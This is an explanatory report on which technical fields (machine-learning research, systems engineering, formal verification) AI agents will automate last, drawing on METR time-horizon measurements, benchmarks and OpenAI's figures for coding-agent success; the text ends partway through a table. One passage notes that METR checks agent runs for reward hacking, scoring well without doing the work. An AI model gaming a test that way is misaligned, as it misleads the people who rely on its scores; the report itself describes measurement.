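# Which Technical Fields Will Resist Automation Longest: Machine-Learning Research, Systems Engineering and Formal Verification

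## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence now does a large part of the technical work that programmers, researchers and mathematicians used to do. Agents do much of this work. An agent is an AI model that works in steps with tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a browser. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, for minutes or days, until it finishes or gives up. Agents do some technical tasks very well and others badly, and their performance often doesn't match how hard people find those tasks.

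Machine-learning research looks for ways to build better AI models, mostly by experiment. Systems and infrastructure engineering keeps software running, along with the servers, networks and databases it runs on. Formal verification uses a computer to prove that a program or a piece of mathematics is correct. Which of these three fields will need human experts longest, and why? The question is about order more than dates. Two people can disagree by ten years about when AI will do all of machine-learning research and still agree that it will do so before it does all of systems engineering.

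The order in which these fields are automated matters for safety because overseeing AI research takes expertise and tools, and automation may produce stronger models faster than it produces either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure. If machine-learning research is automated first, more capable models will arrive while people are still building containment and proofs largely by hand. Automating verification or systems engineering early could have some of those defences ready before the models arrive.

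### One ordinary task from each field

Suppose a team has changed a small language model in four ways at once, and its score on some test has gone up by two points. To find out which changes helped, a researcher runs an ablation, which means removing one change, retraining the model with everything else the same, and comparing the scores. Training involves chance (the starting values of the model's parameters, the order of the data), so the same recipe gives a slightly different score each time. The researcher therefore has to train every version several times to learn how big a difference must be to be meaningful. Training the full model and the four ablated versions five times each takes 25 runs. The researcher then has to interpret the results. Two of the changes may overlap, so that removing either one alone doesn't affect the score but removing both erases the gain. Removing one change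 at a time will miss this. The result may also fail to hold on a larger model.

Most of the labour in AI research is coding and waiting. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, divides the work between research engineers, who write the code for experiments, watch for crashes and fix bugs, and research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results. The scientists' work depends on research judgment, which means choosing questions, designing tests and deciding what results mean when no quick check exists. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) thinks that AI can already automate large parts of the engineering, and perhaps all of it, but is unsure how much of the research it will automate.

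In a typical systems engineering problem, customers of an online shop report that payments are failing. The payment service's logs show only that it waited thirty seconds for the accounts service and gave up. The accounts service is waiting for a database that has no free connections, because a reporting job has taken them. Another team changed that job in the morning, and it now opens a new connection for every row it reads and never closes one. The symptom and the fault are three steps apart, in code that different teams own. An engineer stops the job and payments recover, but the engineer still has to decide whether the job was the cause or whether stopping it only freed enough connections to hide another fault.

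Agents already help with this kind of work. Toner and colleagues quote an account from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saying that its security engineers feed error traces from an incident to its coding agent and now resolve problems that usually took 10 to 15 minutes of reading by hand about three times as quickly. This work also overlaps with machine-learning research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a task list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts keeping large computing clusters healthy and keeping a public AI service stable as parts of AI research and development.

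Formal verification needs an exact statement of what a program is supposed to do, which people in the field call a specification. Take a routine that sorts a list of numbers. Its output must be in order, and its output must be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items, each the same number of times. Leave out the permutation and the specification is worthless, because a routine that always returns the empty list satisfies the other condition perfectly. For every list `xs`, then, the engineer has to prove

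`Sorted(sort xs) ∧ Perm(sort xs, xs)`

where the symbol in the middle means "and". Say the routine sorts by insertion: it returns an empty list unchanged, and it handles any longer list by sorting everything after the first item and then slotting the first item into place. The proof has the same shape. An empty list is already in order. For a longer list, assume that the routine has sorted the tail correctly, and prove a smaller fact, that slotting an item into an ordered list gives an ordered list with exactly that item added. By induction both conditions hold for lists of every length, which no amount of testing could establish.

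The engineer writes the proof in a proof assistant, software such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The software can't check whether the specification describes what anyone wanted. The specification above doesn't limit running time, so a sorting routine too slow to use would still pass.

### Three things people mean by a "ceiling"

People who talk about AI hitting a ceiling conflate what current models can do, how difficult a field's hardest work is, and limits that no human or machine can pass.

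Most measurements capture reach. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In SWE-Bench, for example, an AI system has to fix real problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The best score was about 2% when the benchmark came out in late 2023, and by May 2026 Clark reported 93.9%. Scores like these tend to overstate what the models can do. Given only the text of a problem report, models find the faulty file far more often in the code collections that SWE-Bench uses than in others. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) treat this as a sign of memorisation in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Benchmarks also favour checkable tasks, those whose success a program can decide quickly and cheaply, so they tend to leave out messy work. Naam (2026) makes the same complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and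 argues that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark-based forecasts imply.

The evaluation organisation METR measures reach by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts from how long human experts take on the same tasks. By Clark's summary of the series, the time horizon of the best models grew more than a thousandfold, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported fast gains and added that they were getting harder to measure. A limit that moves this quickly is, by itself, little help in predicting which field will resist automation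 longest.

A field's complexity ceiling is the difficulty of the hardest work the field routinely needs, measured in skilled-human time. It can be compared with a model's time horizon, which is also measured in hours. In machine-learning research, a single ablation may take a researcher a day or two, but the ceiling is well above that, at something like spending months working out why a promising training method fails at large scale and what to do instead. In systems engineering, the ceiling might be moving a live service to a new storage system without losing data, and in formal verification, it might be proving a whole operating-system kernel correct.

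The word "routinely" means that once-in-a-generation inventions don't set a field's ceiling, since a field can go for years without one. In Clark's picture of machine learning, people mostly scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale again. An idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, comes along only occasionally. If so, AI could automate most of the field without inventing the next transformer. Someone who thinks that choosing a good direction is weekly work, and that most of the difficulty lies there, will put the ceiling much higher. Much of the disagreement about machine-learning research is over which of these views is right.

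A ceiling can also rise. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. Such a field could still need experts long after AI had taken over everything they did ten years earlier.

### Limits that bind people too

The best-known proven limit in computer science is undecidability, which means that no program can decide every property of every program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no program can always tell whether another program sorts correctly. Suppose such a checker existed. Take a program P that may or may not stop, and write a new program that first runs P, throws away the result and then sorts its own input correctly. The new program sorts if and only if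 P stops, so the checker would settle whether any P stops, which Turing proved impossible.

Neither people nor machines can always tell whether an arbitrary program stops, so the theorem doesn't guarantee work for verification engineers. Their job is to prove that one particular program, which somebody wrote for a purpose and often with the proof in mind, meets one particular specification. An AI model can attempt the same proof, and the proof assistant will check it just as it checks a person's. The model will fail to prove some true statements about some programs, but there is no reason to think that an engineer would do better on those.

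Physics and money set other shared limits. A training run that takes three weeks on the available chips takes that long whether a person or a machine starts it. Such limits can slow a whole field, but they don't preserve a role for humans in it.

### Automating a task, a job or a field

Estimates of automation risk can depend on whether they score whole occupations or separate tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes a well-known study in which Frey and Osborne had experts score 702 US occupations on how far computers could take them over, and put 47% of jobs at high risk. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes that estimates based on the tasks within each occupation are often lower. An occupation may consist mostly of tasks a computer can do and still include a few it can't.

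A job usually combines several tasks, according to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026). AI automates a task when it does the task from start to finish. It automates a job when nobody needs to hire a person for that bundle of tasks any more, and a field when the field could keep doing its hardest routine work with no human experts. A task can disappear while the jobs that included it remain, as happened at OpenAI. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes attendance falling during the year as researchers turned to coding agents, until one team stopped the sessions and spent the time on other improvements to its systems.

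AI is also likely to automate jobs several steps at a time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps, in which the gain from automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring ones. If an agent can write the code for an ablation but can't launch the runs, a person still has to launch them. Once it can also launch and monitor the runs and tabulate the scores, the person can hand over the whole sequence at once.

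Epoch AI proposes rating single tasks from 0 to 5, abbreviated here as automation levels AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column applies the scale to the payment outage.

| Level | What the AI does | The outage at that level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The engineer reads the logs alone |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups or brainstorming; the work itself doesn't change | The engineer asks what an error code means |
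| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An agent searches the logs on request |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent investigates each service the engineer points it to |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | An agent finds the reporting job and proposes stopping it |
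| AL5 | Does all of it with little or no human involvement | An agent stops the job and repairs the code |

Epoch AI rated more than sixty tasks in AI research this way. A high average across those tasks wouldn't mean the field was automated, because the least automatable ones could still hold it back. OpenAI expects such tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to limit overall progress, however fast the other work gets. Some tasks may also disappear. For example, AI systems that share information in other ways may never need to write the summary memos that human researchers write for each other.

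### Being helped and being replaced

From AL1 to AL4 a person still does some of the work, and most of the evidence about AI at work comes from that range. In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours each to make a fine-tuning script (one that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model, Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. The speed-up was large, about 1.8 times, but people still had to spend hours on the task.

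OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under a person's direction and can finish a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the six months before the announcement, they also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

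AI that looks like assistance to the worker using it can replace another worker. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor.

The presence of a human also does not prove that the work needs one. Margondai and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and conclude that naive combinations often do worse than the stronger partner alone. Most of those experiments used older and simpler systems than today's agents, so the result may not carry over. But the problem still applies to the outage at AL4. An engineer who approves every fix an agent proposes may be catching its worst mistakes or may only be adding delay, and nobody can tell which without comparing outcomes with and without the approval step.

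## How task length is measured, and whether one number fits every field

Time horizons and complexity ceilings are both measured in hours, but the gap between them is meaningful only if an hour of human work is about equally hard for a model in every field. On that assumption, if a field's hardest routine work takes a month and the best model can handle tasks that take a day, the model is a little over four doublings short. Human time predicts a model's success well on software tasks, which METR used to develop its measure, but badly in some other kinds of work.

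### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR starts by choosing a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task asks for a working function or a trained classifier, and comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

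METR then pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-examination of METR's data, reports that there were typically about four attempts per task. METR excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that treats each doubling as an equal step. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

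The people METR hires start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Insiders are faster. The engineer who built the payment service might trace the outage described earlier in twenty minutes, while a newcomer might need a day. Estimates of a field's ceiling based on how long insiders say their hardest work takes will therefore be too low by METR's measure.

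Next come the agents. METR runs each one six times on every task and looks for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the work. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

`ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)`

Here `t` is the human time in minutes, `p` is the model's chance of success, and `p / (1 − p)` is the odds of success. The number `α` is higher for more capable models, and `β` is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task gets twice as long. At the 50% point the odds are even, the left side is zero, and so `t50 = 2^(α/β)`. At the 80% point the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, which gives

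`t80 = t50 / 2^(1.39/β)`

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on `β`. When `β` is small, the curve is shallow and the 80% horizon is far below the 50% one.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a convenient example. METR's first figures for it, which the forum user tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The second figure is about 2.45 doublings below the first, so `β` is 1.39 divided by 2.45, or roughly 0.57. Now imagine a steeper model with the same 50% horizon and a `β` of 1.39. Its 80% horizon is exactly one doubling lower, at about 68 minutes. The two models have the same headline number and behave quite differently:

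| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success | The steeper model's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | over 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 84% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 8% |

If GPT-5's success curve kept the same shape for very short tasks, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could swing the result. The missing figure matters for judging when a model could run something unattended, because a 50% success rate is of little use for that and even 80% is poor.

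Near its 50% horizon, a model succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. Repeated runs on the same task agreed unanimously 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if length alone set the odds. So among tasks of any given length, something other than length determines which ones a model can do.

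### Why success falls with length at all

A long task offers more chances to go wrong. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out the simplest version of this idea, in which a task has `n` independent steps and the agent gets each one wrong with probability `ε`. The number of steps it can finish with overall success rate `q` is then

`n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε`

With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If the error rate halves, that rises to 138 steps. Under this model, a steady fall in the error rate makes the time horizon grow exponentially, without any sudden leap in ability.

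The same formula also sets the ratio between the two horizons. Since `ln(0.8)` is about 0.32 times `ln(0.5)`, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25, so the real success curve is shallower than independent errors would predict.

One explanation is that agents make most of their fatal mistakes early, so an agent that gets through the first hour is fairly safe in the second. The philosopher Toby Ord first argued that the risk per minute was constant, and later decided that it declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a time-horizon curve can't establish whether the risk declines, because a mixture of tasks with different constant risks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind of task and eight hours on another, meaning that its chance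 of still being on track halves over each such period. With equal numbers of both, it succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. Someone who saw only those averages would conclude that the risk drops sharply after the first hour, though it is constant on each kind of task.

If the mixture explanation is right, a field full of the difficult kind of task could resist automation even at task lengths that agents handle well in other fields, and its ceiling in hours would not show this.

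### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour, and that horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR replaced the original 170 tasks with the 228 of Time Horizon 1.1 and re-estimated 14 models. Some horizons moved a long way. GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, to under four minutes. The models were the same as before. METR had mainly changed the tasks, and that was enough to change the apparent pace of progress:

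| Models counted from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is the same in both columns partly because METR carried over its old estimates for the oldest models instead of rerunning them. In both columns, the doubling time gets shorter the later the count begins.

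Time Horizon 1.1 almost immediately had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. It had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the guess to over 100 hours. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

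Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, with new and harder tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. The doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year, compared with a little over threefold at the old doubling time of seven months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, many of the new tasks are much longer than anything in the original suite and some are more open-ended. Models did worse on work that called for judgment than on code.

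Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling every 3.6 months would give around 70 hours by late November, but METR measured 27. Either the February figure was too high, which its interval easily allows, or an hour of the new tasks is harder for models than an hour of the old ones, or both.

Measuring even longer tasks will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

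Cotra doubts that hours are a useful measure at that length. One person has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A month's work can usually be split among several people working in parallel, and a project of several years nearly always can. If most big projects consist of shorter ones, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra expects this to work only in part, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Even so, a field's ceiling should count the longest piece of work that can't be divided. A field whose largest projects take years may have a ceiling of only a few weeks if those projects divide well, and a puzzle that one researcher has to hold in mind for six months may be harder to automate.

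### How far the hours can be trusted

METR's fit treats each task's human time as known, although the figure often comes from a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reworked the analysis to carry that uncertainty through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's timings were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be as low as about 5 hours or as high as about 28.

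Such errors don't change the doubling time because they multiply every horizon by the same factor. On a logarithmic chart, they shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

Failed attempts are one likely source of error. If one fast engineer finishes a task in two hours and three others give up, METR records two hours, though a typical engineer would need longer. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%. If METR also gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, its time estimates for the long tasks would be too low. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter. Nobody outside METR has the data to test this.

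Even with perfect timings, a tenfold increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that it mostly does, but that tasks taking 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are about equally hard for a model. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. When Nguyen and Fithian scored each model's ability without converting it into hours, the rescaled scores almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may be a good record of general ability at software tasks but a rougher guide to the length of task a model can complete.

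Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. This is a problem for a complexity ceiling, because even if we know that a field's hardest work is ten times longer than what models can now do, we can't tell how much better the models have to get. Most of METR's timed tasks are under 30 hours long, and nobody knows whether difficulty climbs steeply or flattens out beyond that.

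### The same method in other fields

METR's tasks directly cover parts of machine-learning research, but they bear on live infrastructure and formal verification only by analogy, so it matters whether the measure works in other fields. In 2025, Thomas Kwa and a colleague named Cheng estimated horizons in other domains for METR. METR reports that the horizons grew exponentially at similar rates but were at very different levels. It expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

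If models' task horizons grow at the same rate in every field, a field where the horizon is shorter lags the others by a fixed time. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows tenfold in about a year, so a field where it is a hundred times shorter stays about two years behind. The order in which fields would be automated could then be worked out from two numbers for each field, its ceiling and the models' current horizon there.

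The rates may no longer match across fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. AI companies have put a lot of effort into training models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up. If task length now doubles every 3.6 months in one field and every seven months in another, the ratio between the two lengths triples each year.

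Not every field yields a usable horizon. Kwa and Cheng found little correlation between human time and model success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether the measure was sound there. A logistic fit will produce a 50% point from almost any data, even when task length has almost nothing to do with success.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen and applications, is closer to everyday work. It has 108 tasks, with a median length of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires following a tutorial, finding the right amount in messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank site, recovering employee details from an old report, and reacting to a new message that changes what it should do. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6,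 had already reached a 50% success rate on METR's software tasks at a length of about 12 hours. Newer models will score higher, but the gap between the two kinds of work is large enough to remain after some progress.

Length still matters in these tasks, since completion falls towards zero on the very longest. But many tasks that people find easy are hard for agents, and human time is a poor guide to which ones. The agents rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. They forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they could have asked the user, and spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. They did worst when they had to work out something that no screen showed them. The payment outage is similar, because the fault is hidden, other teams keep changing the system, and whoever is fixing it may have to ask the person who knows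 the answer. If systems engineering resembles this benchmark more than it resembles METR's tasks, a ceiling in hours will make it look easier to automate than it is.

The scoring rule also matters. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, more than twice its completion rate, but an expense claim that is mostly right still gets sent back. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring. Naam sees a similar gap inside companies, where 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure.

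### Where length hardly matters

The most puzzling result for the idea of a limit in hours comes from ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 tasks drawn from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupational tasks. They included only tasks where a language model could plausibly save at least a tenth of the time. People with experience of the job scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. On average, 60% of answers passed.

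Task length made little difference to the pass rate, which fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to a little over 53%, when a task took people ten times as long. On GPT-5's curve from METR's tasks, the same increase in length would cut a 60% success rate to about 19%. Mertens and colleagues call METR's steep pattern a crashing wave, because a small improvement in the models suddenly lets them complete a band of longer tasks. Their data look more like a rising tide, with newer models improving by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

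Trying to read a time horizon off this flatter curve shows how badly the measure can fail. The fitted line for answers that pass is

`ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(t)`

and, with `t` in minutes, it agrees with the 60% average. Its 50% point is at 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours of work. Its 80% point is at under three seconds. Nobody should believe either number. The curve is so flat that a small change in the required success rate moves the horizon from a fraction of a minute to several weeks.

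Doubling times can also mislead. Mertens and colleagues report one of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's. But on their curve, doubling the task length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, compared with about 14 near the middle of GPT-5's curve, so each doubling represents a much smaller improvement. Task length doubled between five and six times in the 15 months they studied, while the pass rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to about 70%. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which gives a much better sense of how fast this work is changing.

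Some of the flatness may come from the method. Workers reported how long each task takes without being timed, and errors in their reports would blur the link between length and success and flatten the curve. The models also answered from a written description of the task, whereas METR's agents had to work through many steps with tools, where mistakes can accumulate more. Pooling many occupations and models can also flatten a curve, but the slope became slightly flatter when Mertens and colleagues controlled for those differences. A sevenfold difference from GPT-5's slope is a lot for measurement error to explain.

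The slope also varies by type of work. Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero in about half of the job families, while pass rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the tasks there that involve text). Where the slope is near zero, a complexity ceiling in hours is meaningless because long tasks are no safer from automation than short ones. People remain necessary in such a field as long as models fail some share of the work at every length, so that share is the number to track.

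## How agents' success varies by task inside AI companies

In a report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents succeed and fail at the tasks its researchers give them. Because one company set all the tasks and scored them by one method, this is the closest thing yet to a fair comparison between kinds of technical work. OpenAI's September report uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, so the November estimates cover some systems engineering as well as machine-learning research.

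### What counts as a success

METR writes its own tasks and can attach a scoring program to each, but a company has only a record of what its staff asked for and what the agent did. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to read these records and judge how each task turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed, which is also an estimate. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

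Leaving out the uncertain cases can make the published success rate misleading. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly worked, 40 clearly failed and 20 could have gone either way, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. Tasks with no quick check are probably the most likely to be classed as uncertain, so the published rates mostly describe tasks that can be checked quickly.

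OpenAI updated its method for the November report, which gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention. This is a hard test, since people often had to step in on the longer tasks in the September data. An agent fails it if a researcher has to point out that it loaded the wrong dataset, even if it then writes a correct evaluation. METR's agents also work alone, but their written instructions are meant to be complete. People at work tend to leave details out of their requests to agents and supply them later, so some interventions make up for a vague request rather than a mistake by the agent.

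### Success by length

Agents did much better in October than in March in both ranges of task length reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The last two come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's pair of figures, with each range placed at its middle length (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes).

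| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough, because a curve fitted to two points passes through both exactly and so gives no estimate of its error. If October's true rates were 47% and 34%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes, and if they were 45% and 36%, it would be nine minutes. The same one-point errors move the 50% horizon only between about two and two and a half hours, because it lies close to the task lengths OpenAI measured.

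Agents in October did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long, so the length of task agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

These rates don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's September announcement of an automated research intern, because OpenAI said only that the system could finish tasks of a few days, not how often it did. If the October curve continues beyond eight hours, agents finish, without human help, about one in six of the tasks that take a person three working days. A manager would not call a human intern with that record reliable, but could still get a lot of work out of one who cost little and could try twenty things at once.

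### Watching a training run and serving a model

Agents' success varies more by kind of work than by task length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model to get answers from it) and serving (doing so for many users at once).

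Task length may explain some of that gap. On the October curve, success falls from 79% to 25% as tasks go from about 18 minutes to nearly 12 hours, so length alone would explain the difference if the serving tasks were about 40 times as long. That is conceivable, since checking on a training run takes a person a few minutes even if the run lasts for weeks, and a change to a serving system can easily take more than a day. But a fortyfold difference between typical tasks is large, and the kind of work probably accounts for some of the gap too.

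An agent's errors are hard to see in serving code, which runs a trained model to answer users' requests. For example, an agent might change the code to store part of the computation for one user's request so that a later request can reuse it. The code can pass every test that sends one request at a time but mix up two users' stored results under heavy traffic. The agent needs a realistic load to find this fault, and it may not be able to create one. The code also has to run fast on particular chips, so it can give correct results and still be too slow.

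When an agent monitors a training run, most of the evidence is already in the logs, including score curves, error messages and hardware readings, and many problems look like earlier ones. But the 79% success rate is also hard to interpret because it doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms. If only five runs in every hundred have a fault, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 95 times and catch none of the faults. Missed faults matter most to a lab that is about to commit three weeks of computing to a run.

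Both tasks are closer to systems engineering than to designing experiments, but agents succeed more than three times as often at one as at the other. OpenAI staff also report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and the number of daily posts in one of its main internal support channels has fallen. "Systems engineering" is therefore too broad a category for predicting what agents can do, since its monitoring work suggests the field will be automated soon, while its serving code suggests that will take a long time.

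### When the tasks change along with the agents

The same two figures show how much an overall success rate depends on what people delegate. A company's researchers might give agents only serving code in March, then shift two-fifths of what they delegate to monitoring by October. If agents still succeeded on 25% of serving-code tasks and 79% of monitoring tasks, the company's success rate would rise from 25% to about 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI reported almost exactly that rise for two-to-four-hour tasks.

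OpenAI cautioned that the figures don't isolate a change in capability, because researchers may have changed what they assigned. The September report describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If they also handed over harder work within each length band, the agents improved by more than the published rates suggest. Without success rates for a fixed set of tasks, there is no way to tell whether the published rates overstate or understate the improvement. METR's suite avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it leaves out the work people actually do.

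Researchers delegate a lot of work to agents despite the failures. At API list prices (what an outside customer would pay), the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The same company's interviewees complained of poor research judgment and "AI slop", output that looks finished but isn't worth having.

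Researchers can use agents heavily despite quite low success rates because delegating can still save time. Say a task takes a researcher three hours, and writing the request and checking the result take 20 minutes. At a 46% success rate, the researcher saves 83 minutes on average and spends 20, a net gain of about an hour. At 25%, the gain is still 25 minutes. But if checking takes an hour and a half, as it might for code that must handle heavy traffic, the researcher loses time at both rates. Whether delegating saves time therefore depends on both the agent's success rate and how long its work takes to check. Heavy use is good evidence that delegating saves time on much of what OpenAI's researchers do, but weaker evidence of the agents' skill. OpenAI notes that spending also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models or when the software around the model changes.

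### Epoch AI's task list and Anthropic's index

To compare kinds of work, someone first has to decide what the kinds are. The US government has long done this for the whole economy with O\*NET, a database that breaks each occupation into its tasks. Epoch AI's list does the same for AI research and development. OpenAI used it in September to sort the tokens its agents produced (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The list has six phases:

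| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving |
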